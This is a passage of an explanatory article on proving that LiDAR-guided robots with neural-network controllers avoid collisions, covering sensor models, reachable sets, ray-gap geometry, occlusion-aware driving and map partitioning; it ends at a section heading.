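# Sensor-based safety verification of autonomous robots: from LiDAR models to closed-loop guarantees

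## The robot, the scanner and the safety claim

Sensor-based safety verification is the effort to prove mathematically that a robot steering by its own sensor readings will not hit anything. The robots are mostly wheeled vehicles, from indoor service robots to model racing cars, and the sensor is often a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The field draws on control theory, the study of how machines respond to commands, and on formal verification, a part of computer science that uses proofs to cover every possible behaviour of a system. Research picked up in the late 2010s, as engineers began using trained neural networks to steer. Unlike a hand-written braking rule, a network with several thousand trained numbers cannot be understood by reading it.

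Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that tests and simulations can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. A proof covers all runs of a model but does not show that the model is realistic. Making the model realistic is the hard part for a robot that steers by LiDAR, because the model has to include the scanner.

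### From light to a list of distances

A LiDAR sends out laser light, detects the reflection and calculates the distance from the time the light took. The light travels out and back, so if the round trip takes τ seconds, the distance to the surface is d = c·τ/2, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The reflection from a wall 10 m away arrives after roughly 67 billionths of a second. A timing error of a quarter of a billionth of a second changes the calculated distance by almost 4 cm.

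A planar scanner sweeps its beam in one plane and measures distance at evenly spaced angles. Each direction is a ray, and the list of distances from one sweep is a scan. Hokuyo's *UST-10/20LX* product page describes a typical 130 g unit that covers 270° in steps of 0.25° and completes a sweep in 25 milliseconds. The maker's *UST-10LX Specification* lists 1,081 measurement steps, with 1,080 gaps between them. The 10-metre version can detect white paper up to 10 m away, but a surface that reflects a tenth of the light only up to 4 m away. Its stated accuracy is plus or minus 40 mm.

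*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) starts with a scan of the same shape for an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The scan's 1,081 rays run from −135° to 135° relative to the car's heading. The team capped the range at 5 m because they found their unit's readings unreliable beyond that. At 5 m, neighbouring rays are about 2 cm apart.

### The closed loop

The scan matters for safety only through what the robot does with it. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, write the cycle as three equations:

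x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = g(x(k))

u(k) = h(y(k))

Here k counts control steps. The state x(k) describes the robot at step k; for the racing car it consists of two position coordinates, the speed and the heading. The function f is the dynamics, which gives the next state from the present state and the command u(k). The function g is the sensor model, which gives the scan y(k) that the LiDAR would report from state x(k). The surroundings are part of g, so moving a wall changes the scan from the same position. The function h is the controller, which computes the command from the scan. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) split h into a perception part, which estimates the state, and a control part, which acts on the estimate. The racing car's network instead turns distances directly into a steering angle.

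Substituting the equations into one another eliminates the scan and the command, giving x(k+1) = f(x(k), h(g(x(k)))), a rule that determines each state from the previous one. A verifier, meaning the person or program that attempts the proof, studies this combined rule.

The equations treat each scan as instantaneous. The modelled car reaches about 2.4 m/s and makes ten steering decisions a second, so it travels about 24 cm between decisions. During a 25-millisecond sweep it would travel about 6 cm. Anyone who relies on the equations has to allow for that movement, usually in the reaction time.

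### The ideal sensor model

The usual choice for g is ideal ray casting. Each ray reports the distance to the first surface in its direction, or the scanner's maximum range if it meets no surface before that. For a robot at position p with heading θ, the ray at angle α to the heading reports

min(R, the smallest r ≥ 0 for which p + r·(cos(θ+α), sin(θ+α)) lies on an obstacle),

where R is the maximum range. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, use the same definition without the cap, as the distance to the nearest obstacle point in the ray's direction.

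If the robot squarely faces a long flat wall 2 m away, the distance along the ray at angle α is 2/cos α metres, which is 2 m straight ahead, 2.31 m at 30° and 4 m at 60°. Beyond about 66° the distance exceeds 5 m, and a scanner capped at 5 m, like the racing car's, reports 5 m. If the robot then turns by one degree, the distance straight ahead changes by less than a millimetre, but the distance along the 60° ray changes by about 12 cm. Ivanov and colleagues single out this sensitivity of rays nearly parallel to a wall as a difficulty for proofs, since slight uncertainty about the heading makes the distance along those rays very uncertain.

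Waite and colleagues call such a noise-free model "canonical". It computes the scan from geometry alone, and they add the faults of the real environment separately. These faults can be large. Ivanov and colleagues observed that when a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scan shows open space where there is a wall.

### The learned controller

The networks in this work are small. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum z. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A tanh unit maps z smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the command. One of the racing-car networks has 5,633 weights and constants. It takes 21 rays picked from the scan, passes them through two layers of 64 tanh units, and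 scales its output to a steering angle between −15° and 15°.

The type of unit in a neural network affects how the proof works. Once a verifier fixes which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. The verifier can in principle check every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Tanh units have no linear pieces, so verifiers bound their curves from above and below.

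Network size limits what can be verified, even in very recent work. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) give a robot a large vision and language model for understanding its task, but route every action through a network with two layers of 32 units, because existing proof tools cannot handle the large model. For indoor navigation, the small network takes 11 LiDAR rays and a short list of numbers from the large model as input.

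### Reachable sets, and what a failed proof means

To prove the robot safe, a verifier starts with a set X₀ of possible starting states. After one step, the possible states are f(x, h(g(x))) for all x in X₀, and repeating the step gives the states after two steps, three steps and so on. Together these make up the reachable set. If it contains no state in which the robot touches an obstacle, no run from X₀ ends in a collision.

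For most robots, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly because the dynamics are nonlinear, the LiDAR readings change abruptly when a ray moves from one wall to another, and the network adds further nonlinearity. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and usually some states that no run enters. If the over-approximation contains no collisions, the reachable set contains none either.

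A proof can fail even when the robot is safe. Suppose the claim is that a car stays at least 0.3 m from the wall, and that every real run keeps 0.45 m away. A loose calculation might produce a set that extends to within 0.25 m of the wall, so the proof fails. The verifier can cut X₀ into smaller pieces and try again, which tightens the result but takes more computing, and it may run out of time first. A failed proof therefore leaves the question undecided. Showing that the robot is unsafe requires a counterexample, an actual starting state from which it collides. The search for one is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the weaker methods, because it is good at finding faults but guarantees nothing when it finds none.

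The racing-car study has an example of the undecided case, a controller that the verification tool could not prove safe or unsafe. After the team covered most of the reflective surfaces, this controller completed all ten real runs without touching a wall. Those runs do not prove it safe either, because a controller that crashes one time in ten will complete ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

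### A well-behaved network can still steer into a collision

Much research on neural networks checks the network by itself, often for robustness, which means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Robustness is useful, but it is a property of h alone, and a collision also depends on f and g. For example, a network that commands "straight ahead" for every scan is perfectly robust, but the robot will hit any wall in its path.

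Even when a property describes a dangerous situation, proving it for the network alone does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined 45 networks that together issue commands to turn an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft. Earlier work had checked statements such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". But whether the turn comes early enough, and what the network commands a second later, depends on how the aircraft flies. Bak and Tran therefore tested the networks in a closed loop, under the favorable assumptions of perfect sensing, immediate execution of each command and an intruder flying straight. Their search usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the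 intruder's path when the network turned it back.

Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. Bak and Tran's method analyses a version of the system with rounded inputs, so they replayed each suspected collision on the original networks before calling the system unsafe.

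Network-level properties are useful when tied to the robot's motion. Corsi and colleagues verify that, for every possible output of the large model, the network does not choose a forbidden action when the ray distances lie in a given region. Such a property might rule out driving forward when the ray ahead is shorter than some threshold. Their simulated indoor robot moves at most about 6 cm per decision, so a modest threshold leaves plenty of room. The same threshold could be useless on a car that covers 24 cm per decision. Corsi and colleagues also make the guarantee conditional on properly calibrated safety sensors.

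### How much room a robot needs

The least a threshold must cover is the stopping distance. A robot moving at speed v keeps going for a reaction time t before its brakes act, and covers v·t. It then slows at a constant rate b. Its speed reaches zero after v/b seconds, and in that time it covers v²/(2b). Altogether it needs

v·t + v²/(2b).

At 2.4 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and an assumed deceleration of 3 m/s², the racing car travels 0.24 m before braking and 0.96 m while braking, or 1.20 m in total. At twice the speed it needs 4.32 m to stop, most of a 5-metre sensing range. An error of up to 4 cm in the measured distance adds 4 cm to the margin.

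Mitsch and colleagues prove a more cautious version, in which the robot may be accelerating at rate A throughout the reaction time. Their safe distance is v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·t²/2 + v·t), which reduces to the basic formula when A is zero. If obstacles can move towards the robot at up to V, the distance must also include the ground they cover while the robot reacts and brakes, which adds V·(t + v/b) when A is zero. For somebody walking at 1.5 m/s towards the car above, this adds 1.35 m and more than doubles the required gap.

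Provided that a robot's distance measurement is correct and its brakes are reliable, the formula determines when it should brake. The formula does not cover steering. The verified racing car has no braking command, runs at constant throttle and must get round the corner by steering alone, so its proof has to include the whole control loop.

### The claim and its conditions

Every guarantee in this field has the same conditional form. If the robot starts in X₀, moves as f describes, drives in surroundings of the assumed kind and receives only scans that the sensor model allows, then it does not collide within the stated time. For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues assumed a starting range 20 cm wide in the middle of a hallway, walls of known dimensions and ideal rays, and required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds. If one of the conditions fails, for example because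 a ray goes missing at the corner, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that car.

Verifiers differ in how they fill in the blanks, as three of the works show.

| Work | Surroundings | Obstacles | Distance information | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Known map | Fixed | Ideal rays, scanner heading constant | Unlimited |
| Ivanov and colleagues | Known hallway | Fixed | Ideal rays | 7 seconds |
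| Mitsch and colleagues | No map | Fixed, or moving up to a known speed | Obstacle position, exact or with bounded error | Unlimited |

If the map is known, the verifier can write down g and compute the scan at every position, but the result holds only for that map. If the map is unknown, the proof must work for obstacles anywhere, and someone must show separately that the scanner locates them well enough.

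A robot cannot prevent a careless driver from hitting it while it stands still, so safety around moving obstacles needs a different definition. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish static safety, in which the robot never touches a fixed obstacle, from passive safety, in which no collision happens while the robot is moving. Passive safety still allows the robot to stop where others cannot avoid hitting it, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stricter version, in which the robot leaves an approaching obstacle enough room to brake.

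All three works in the table make worst-case claims, which cover every run the model allows. Safety claims can also be probabilistic. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses the same racing-car loop but adds random noise to each of its 21 rays, so one starting state can lead to many different runs, some more likely than others. Mitra and colleagues tabulate nine groups of methods for camera-based systems. Five give non-probabilistic guarantees, and the others offer probabilities, statistical estimates or protection at run time. Corsi and colleagues set a 99.99% confidence level for most of their certificates, but this refers to the random sampling inside their verification tool and doesn't measure how often the robot will avoid a collision.

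Computing the reachable set step by step normally proves safety only for a finite time, such as 7 seconds in 70 steps. A claim about unlimited time needs an argument that holds for any number of steps. Mitsch and colleagues use an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For fixed obstacles, their invariant is that the robot's distance to any obstacle exceeds v²/(2b), the distance it needs to stop. If each decision keeps that true, it stays true however long the robot drives.

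The racing-car study followed a typical order of work. The team built models of the car's motion and its LiDAR, trained the networks on those models, tried to verify the closed loop, and then drove the real car. Training and verification both relied on ideal rays, and the networks received real scans only after both steps.

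## What a scan can and cannot tell the controller

Some safety claims are false for every possible controller, because the scan lacks information needed to steer safely. Simple geometry is often enough to find these cases before anyone trains a network or starts a proof. Most occur even with an ideal scanner.

### States that share a scan

Two states x₁ and x₂ are indistinguishable when they produce the same scan, g(x₁) = g(x₂). A memoryless controller computes each command from the current scan alone, so it gives the same command in both states. The set S(x) contains the commands that keep the robot safe when it starts in state x. If S(x₁) and S(x₂) have no command in common, the controller fails in at least one of the two states, however well it was trained.

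When more than two states share a scan, checking them in pairs is not enough. Suppose the safe commands are left or straight in one state, straight or right in another, and left or right in a third. Any two of these states share a safe command, but no command is safe in all three.

Suppose a building has two T-junctions with identical walls, but the left branch leads to a descending staircase at one and the right branch does at the other. A planar scanner sweeps above the floor, so it reports open space over the stairs and the two scans match. Whichever way a controller turns in response to this scan, the robot will fall at one of the junctions. Stopping is safe at both, so a robot with brakes can stay safe by giving up its task, but the racing car has no such option because it cannot brake.

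Different states can produce the same scan without causing harm if the same command suits all of them. Ivanov and colleagues treat their track as a square with four right-hand corners, so matching positions in the four hallways produce the same scan and require the same steering.

A single range scan also doesn't measure velocity, because the distances depend only on the robot's position, heading and surroundings. A car 2 m from a wall therefore receives the same scan at 2.4 m/s, when it needs 1.20 m to stop, and at 4.8 m/s, when it needs 4.32 m. A memoryless controller with brakes would always have to assume the higher speed and start braking 4.32 m from the wall, even when the car is moving slowly.

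A single scan also doesn't measure the velocity of other objects, and caution helps less with this gap. Suppose a cart 2 m straight ahead is rolling sideways and the robot is too close to stop. The robot has to pass behind the cart by steering opposite to the cart's motion, but one scan doesn't show which way the cart is rolling.

### What memory restores

The controller can estimate speed by comparing two successive scans. If the distance to the wall ahead falls from 2.00 m to 1.76 m in 0.1 s, the car is approaching at 2.4 m/s. But if each reading is accurate to ±40 mm, the change in distance could be off by up to 80 mm and the speed by up to 0.8 m/s.

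Comparing scans further apart reduces this error to 0.08/T m/s, where T is the time between them in seconds, but the car may change speed in that time. If it can gain or lose 3 m/s every second, its present speed may differ from its average over the interval by up to 1.5·T m/s. The sum of the two errors is smallest at about T = 0.23 s, where it is still 0.7 m/s.

A filter usually does better. It predicts the next state from the dynamics and the last command, then corrects the prediction with the new scan. A worst-case bound on the filter's output requires bounds on both the scanner's error and the error in the dynamics.

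A controller that remembers past scans still cannot recover information that none of them contained. In a long, bare hallway with both ends out of range, successive scans are identical at any speed, so the robot needs another sensor, such as a wheel encoder, to measure its speed. Memory lets the controller distinguish the two T-junctions if the robot passed something different on the way to each. But if the robot started on one of two identical floors, its whole history of scans may be the same on both. Two starting states are indistinguishable to a controller with memory exactly when the same commands produce the same sequence of scans from both.

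Memory also makes the proof larger, because whatever the controller stores becomes part of the closed loop's state and the reachable set has to include it.

### The gaps between rays

A scan can also miss an object that stands between two rays. At 5 m, the rays of the full scan are only about 2 cm apart. The smallest racing-car networks use just 21 rays spread over 230°, which leaves 20 gaps of 11.5°, each about 1 m wide at 5 m.

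A round obstacle of width w, with its centre at distance D, fits between two rays separated by the angle Δ if

w < 2·D·sin(Δ/2).

The table applies this formula to the three ray counts that Ivanov and colleagues tried and to the full scan, with the range capped at 5 m.

| Rays | Spacing | Gap at 5 m | 10 cm post can go undetected | 50 cm obstacle can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 over 230° | 11.5° | 1.00 m | beyond 0.5 m | beyond 2.5 m |
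| 41 over 230° | 5.75° | 0.50 m | beyond 1.0 m | only at the edge of the range |
| 61 over 230° | 3.83° | 0.33 m | beyond 1.5 m | never |
| 1,081 over 270° | 0.25° | 2.2 cm | never | never |

Even the full scan can miss a 1 cm thick cable more than about 2.3 m away, but at least one ray always hits a 3 cm thick chair leg within the 5 m range.

As the robot moves, its rays move too, but they may reach a missed obstacle too late for the robot to avoid it. Suppose a post 10 cm wide is centred 10 cm to the left of the car's line of travel. With 21 rays, the ray straight ahead passes the post with 5 cm to spare, and the next ray to the left does not touch it until the car is about 74 cm away. Any car wider than 10 cm will hit the post if it keeps going straight, and the racing car could not stop from top speed within 74 cm even if it had brakes.

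Long walls cannot fit in the gaps between rays, so 21 rays are enough to detect the sides of an empty hallway. Ivanov and colleagues reduced the number of rays because verification time grows exponentially with it, and their tool could handle only about 40. Using fewer rays requires a stronger assumption about the surroundings. The proof for 21 rays applies to a hallway with no narrow objects in it, and the scan cannot confirm that there are none.

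A designer could reduce the number of missed obstacles by giving the network the shortest distance in each 11.5° sector instead of the distance along one selected ray. The verifier would then have to model about 46 rays for each input, which would undo much of the benefit of using fewer inputs.

### From visible range to a speed limit

A robot that may meet a fixed obstacle just beyond its view has to be able to stop within the distance it can see. If that distance is R, the stopping formula requires v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ R. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

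v = √(b²t² + 2bR) − b·t.

With a 0.1 s reaction time, 3 m/s² braking and a 5 m range, the speed limit is about 5.2 m/s. Doubling the range to 10 m raises the limit only to about 7.5 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a person may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the limit for the 5 m range falls to about 3.9 m/s.

R has to be the distance at which the scanner is certain to detect the obstacle, which may be much less than the range on the data sheet. With 21 rays, a ray is certain to hit a 10 cm post only when the post's near side is within about 45 cm of the scanner. That limits the speed to about 1.4 m/s, well below the racing car's top speed. For a 50 cm obstacle, the limit is about 3.4 m/s.

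A robot going too fast may still be metres from an obstacle when a collision becomes unavoidable. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that checking the present distance is not enough, because whether the robot can still avoid a collision depends on its dynamics, actuation limits and sensing horizon, and on the obstacle's motion.

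Visible range also changes along the route. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view of the road shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. The car brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. By the formula above, it could drive at up to 21 m/s when it sees 50 m ahead, but only 11.3 m/s when it sees 15 m. At its target speed of 15 m/s, it needs 25.5 m to stop.

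The comparison covers three versions of the planner, each tested with and without a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest. The version that considers only visible vehicles keeps its speed and cannot stop in time. Adding a safety filter, which checks each plan against everything that might be hidden, prevents the collision. But the filter does nothing for the first two seconds and then brakes hard, whether or not a vehicle is there. If the road is clear, the car speeds up again until the filter next intervenes. The third version plans for the shrinking view and slows down early. The filter alone is enough to stop the car in time, so planning ahead mainly makes the drive smoother. These results assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

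### Traffic that may be hiding

A parked vehicle can reduce the visible range in one direction to a few metres. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Education Week, 2026). Braking at a steady 8 m/s², a car moving at 6 mph needs another 45 cm to stop. On Waymo's account, the car reacted promptly but was already too close to stop in time when the child came into view.

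Nyberg and colleagues list three earlier Waymo collisions, in 2023 and 2024, in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid the other road user.

Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) point out in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* that treating hidden space as empty is unsafe, but treating all of it as occupied makes a vehicle needlessly cautious. Set-based methods take a middle course by assuming that a road user may be anywhere out of sight but limiting how fast it can come out.

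*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) applies this idea to driving with a road map. The program finds each place where the edge of the car's view cuts across a traffic lane. It discards edges that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or that lack right of way. At each remaining edge it places one imaginary vehicle, which may be anywhere along the edge, point up to 22.5° to either side of the lane direction and travel at anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit.

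The program then computes all the ground the imaginary vehicle could occupy, given a maximum acceleration of 10 m/s² and the lane's shape. A real vehicle deeper in the hidden area would have to cross the same edge later, so the computed region covers it too.

The car follows a new plan only if, after the next 0.1 s of driving, it will still have an emergency manoeuvre that avoids every such region. Otherwise it carries out the emergency manoeuvre it verified one step earlier. If the car starts with a safe manoeuvre, it therefore always has one. Stopping is a suitable emergency manoeuvre while the car stays in its own lane. Once the car has begun to cross another lane, stopping may block other traffic, so the manoeuvre must be guaranteed to clear the lane in time.

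In one of their simulations, a car joins a main road at a T-junction where a container blocks its view to the east until it is about 2 m from the lane. If its planner reacts only to visible vehicles, the car arrives at 9 m/s and brakes too late, and it collides with an oncoming car if the other driver is speeding by 10% or the road is wet. If the planner also accounts for the imaginary vehicle, the car slows to about 2.4 m/s before it can see far enough to proceed. A vehicle travelling at 110% of the main road's speed limit covers about 35 m in the 2.25 s that the planner allows for an emergency stop from 9 m/s.

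The result depends on the assumed top speed of hidden traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain why such an assumption is necessary. A hidden vehicle going fast enough would make it unsafe to pull out, however large the gap, so a car that allowed for every speed would drive far too defensively. Orzechowski and colleagues' guarantee therefore no longer holds if a hidden vehicle travels at 130% of the limit. It also assumes perfect perception, an accurate map and correct knowledge of the car's position on that map.

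An alternative is to estimate how likely it is that someone is in the hidden area. Zhang and Fisac note in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) that planners of this kind can drive less cautiously but do not guarantee safety. Their own method assumes the worst case and models driving as a pursuit game in which the car can react after the hidden vehicle appears. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Zheng, Yang and colleagues use the reachable sets of hypothetical vehicles to set speed limits that change with the situation.

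A controller that remembers earlier observations can rule out some hidden road users. If a stretch of road was visibly empty a moment ago, nobody can be far inside it now. Orzechowski and colleagues did not use earlier observations, and in one simulation their car slowed more than necessary after a passing vehicle blocked a lane that had been partly visible just before.

Tan and colleagues measured the benefit of memory in eight recorded traffic scenes. For each candidate road user in a hidden area, their program searches for a past path that never crosses space the car could see was empty, and it drops the candidate if it finds none. Extending the memory from one past frame to 20 removed about 18% of the candidates. This modest gain is not safe to use directly in a proof, because the program tries only a limited sample of past paths and may drop a candidate that had a possible path outside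 the sample. A guarantee requires the remaining set to contain every road user who could be there.

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends worst-case reasoning to robots that operate outside traffic lanes. The method enlarges each hidden region in every direction by V·s + r, where V is the top speed of a hidden obstacle, s is the look-ahead time, and r allows for perception error and the sizes of the robot and obstacle. The method allows a command only if a prepared backup manoeuvre would stay clear of the growing region and end in a state from which the robot can remain safe. In a hardware test, a wheeled robot using this method steered away from a blind corner before another robot emerged, while a controller that considered only visible obstacles collided.

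Their theorem guarantees that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle that stays within the speed limit, but only if the robot still has a valid backup manoeuvre after each new observation changes the hidden regions. A moving obstacle can break this assumption by creating a new hidden region close to the robot. The theorem also requires the backup manoeuvre to be safe at every moment, but the software checks it only at sampled moments.

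In crowded simulations, the method completed 86 of 100 runs for a robot with limited turning and 70 of 100 for one with limited braking. The other runs ended when the robot collided or had no permitted command. The method still did better than the five methods Kim and colleagues compared it with.

### A bound on every controller

So far, each limit has come from the geometry of a particular situation. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive a general limit. They describe a sensor by the probability of each reading in each state, and a task by a reward between 0 and 1 for each action. They then compute an upper bound on the average reward of any controller, whatever its size or training. If the reward is 1 for safe passage and 0 for a collision, this is an upper bound on the probability of getting through safely.

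For a single decision, the ceiling depends on two numbers. One is R₀, the best average reward the robot can earn by choosing a fixed action without looking at the sensor. The other is the mutual information I between reading and state, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average. It is zero if the readings are unrelated to the state. To combine them, Majumdar and colleagues use a measure of the difference between two probabilities p and q:

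D(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The best achievable reward R* is at most the largest p between 0 and 1 for which D(p‖R₀) ≤ I. This ceiling, called the task-relevant information potential, rises when the sensor provides more information (a larger I) or when the task is easier to do without the sensor (a larger R₀).

The inequality holds because information limits how much a sensor can help. If the controller were given readings from other, unrelated occasions, its average reward would be at most R₀. The statistical difference between this scrambled situation and the real one is exactly I, and the difference between their average rewards, as measured by D, cannot exceed I.

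If the rolling cart is equally likely to roll left or right, a robot that always steers the same way avoids it half the time, so R₀ = 0.5. A single scan contains no information about the cart's direction, so I = 0 and the ceiling is also 0.5. A motion sensor that reports the direction correctly 72% of the time provides about 0.1 of information, in the units of the formula, and raises the ceiling to 0.72. The robot can reach that ceiling by acting on the sensor's report.

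For tasks with several steps, the calculation works backwards from the last step and applies the same inequality at each one. The result also covers controllers that remember every past reading. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps, because the procedure considers every sequence of earlier actions. With ten actions, 10,000 sequences lead to the fifth step. In simple systems, exact formulas give the information and the rewards. In others, Majumdar and colleagues estimate them from random samples and add a margin so that the ceiling holds with a chosen confidence, which is 95% in their obstacle example.

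The first test is a standard puzzle in which a robot has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from every starting position, so the robot doesn't need to know where it is. This blind plan earns 3.425 on average. The computed ceiling with a sensor that provides no information is only slightly higher, at 3.5.

In the second test, a robot has to follow a falling ball that may drift either way, so no plan works well without sensing. A controller with a noiseless sensor scored higher than the maximum possible with a sufficiently noisy one, which proves that the noisy sensor limits performance.

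The third test is closest to a LiDAR robot. Six round obstacles stand at random about 1 m ahead, and the robot picks one of ten paths after a single reading from a depth sensor with a 90° view. The distances are noisy, and each ray has a 5% chance of missing an obstacle. With five rays, the ceiling on any controller's success rate is 0.79, so at least 21% of random layouts will end in a collision. A trained network with 50 rays avoided a collision about 86% of the time. At 1 m, the gaps between rays are about 39 cm with five rays and about 3 cm with 50. Range also matters, since a network with a 1.5 m range exceeded the ceiling for a 0.9 m range.

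These results can prove that a requirement is impossible to meet. If a robot has to get through 95% of layouts, no controller using the five-ray sensor can meet that requirement, however long it is trained. But a ceiling above 95% would not show that any controller meets it, since the true best may be lower. The ceiling also doesn't show how well a particular controller performs, because it is the same for a well-trained network and for one with random weights. The reward is an average over layouts, so it can be high even if the robot always crashes in some of them.

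Even the impossibility result depends on the sensor model. If the real sensor provides more information than the modeled one, a controller could exceed the computed upper bound. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work.

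## Proving safety by dividing the map into regions

To prove that a particular controller is safe, a verifier has to work out how the scan changes as the robot moves and how the network responds. In a 2018 preprint and a 2019 conference paper, Sun and colleagues showed how to do this for a robot on a known map.

The robot moves on a flat floor among straight walls and polygonal obstacles. Its LiDAR casts rays in every direction, and a ReLU network controls it. It has linear dynamics, meaning that x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) for fixed matrices A and B. The program computes a set of starting states from which the robot never collides, however long it drives, so the user does not have to choose a set in advance.

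### Distance as a function of position

Suppose a ray points in a fixed direction e, a vector of length 1, and meets a straight wall. The wall consists of points z with n·z = c, where the vector n is perpendicular to the wall and c is a constant. From position p, the ray hits the wall at the point p + r·e, so n·(p + r·e) = c. Solving for the distance gives

r = (c − n·p)/(n·e).

Only p varies, so r is an affine function of p, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate. For example, if a wall is at x = 6 m and the ray points 60° from the perpendicular, then r = 12 − 2x. Moving 10 cm towards the wall shortens the reading by 20 cm, wherever the robot starts.

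The formula is no longer affine once the robot turns, because e changes too and the robot's heading appears inside a cosine in the denominator. At 2 m from a flat wall, a ray at 50° to the perpendicular measures 3.11 m and a ray at 70° measures 5.85 m. A straight-line estimate for a ray at 60° would be their average, 4.48 m, but that ray measures 4 m. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the scanner's heading never changes, and give the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that always faces the same way.

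### Cutting the map where a ray changes walls

The formula also requires the ray to keep hitting the same wall. When a ray moves past the corner of a crate, its reading jumps to the distance of whatever is behind the crate. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor into regions in which each ray hits the same edge from every position. They call a region imaging-adapted if the points that each ray hits, as the robot moves through the region, form a single line segment. Inside such a region, the whole scan is an affine function of position.

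The edge that a ray hits changes only when the ray passes over a corner. At that moment the robot is on the line that runs from the corner in the direction opposite to the ray. For every corner and every ray, the program draws this line until it meets an obstacle or a wall, and divides the floor along it.

These cuts are enough to ensure that each ray hits the same edge from every position in a region. If a ray hit different edges from two positions in the same region, it would pass over a corner as the robot moved along the straight path between them. The robot would be on a cut at that point, which is impossible because no cut runs through the inside of a region.

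The program then finds where the cuts cross, using a standard technique called a plane sweep. An imaginary line moves down the map, and the program tests two cuts only when they are neighbours along that line. For M segments with I crossings, the work grows in proportion to (M + I)·log M. Finally, the program traces the smallest closed loops in this mesh of lines. Each loop outlines a region, and the program stores one affine formula per ray for each region.

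A small example shows the result. A room measures 6 m from west to east and 4 m from south to north. A crate 1 m square stands 3 m from the west wall and 1 m from the south wall. The robot has two rays, one pointing east and one pointing west. The cuts for the east ray run from the crate's two western corners to the west wall, and those for the west ray run from its eastern corners to the east wall. All other cuts lie along existing edges. If x is the distance from the west wall in metres, the four regions have these formulas:

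| Region | East ray | West ray |
|---|---|---|
| West of the crate (x from 0 to 3) | 3 − x | x |
| East of the crate (x from 4 to 6) | 6 − x | x − 4 |
| Strip along the north wall | 6 − x | x |
| Strip along the south wall | 6 − x | x |

The two strips produce the same scans, so a memoryless controller steers the same way in both.

The method could also handle a scanner with a maximum range. For a fixed ray direction and wall, the positions where the reading just reaches the maximum lie on a line parallel to the wall. Beyond this line the reading is constant, and therefore still affine, so the program would only need to cut the regions along these lines as well.

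### How the number of regions grows

A map with 8 corners and 8 rays gave 111 regions. The largest test, with 12 corners and 298 rays, gave 142,487 regions in 86.6 seconds on an ordinary computer. The table shows all the results for 12 corners, with the region count divided by the square of the number of rays.

| Rays | Regions | Time | Regions ÷ rays² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 s | 2.1 |
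| 38 | 2,418 | 0.5 s | 1.7 |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s | 1.6 |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37.1 s | 1.6 |
| 298 | 142,487 | 86.6 s | 1.6 |

Sun and colleagues write that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of rays and corners, but in their own figures it grows roughly with the square of the number of rays. Geometry explains why, since the number of cuts is at most the number of corners times the number of rays, and M straight cuts can cross at most M(M − 1)/2 times. Adding corners had a milder effect in these tests. With about 120 rays, each extra pair of corners added some 3,000 regions.

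At the same rate, a scan with 1,081 rays would produce about 1.9 million regions. Dividing the map would still be feasible, but the later stages would have to examine the network in every region.

### Checking a single step

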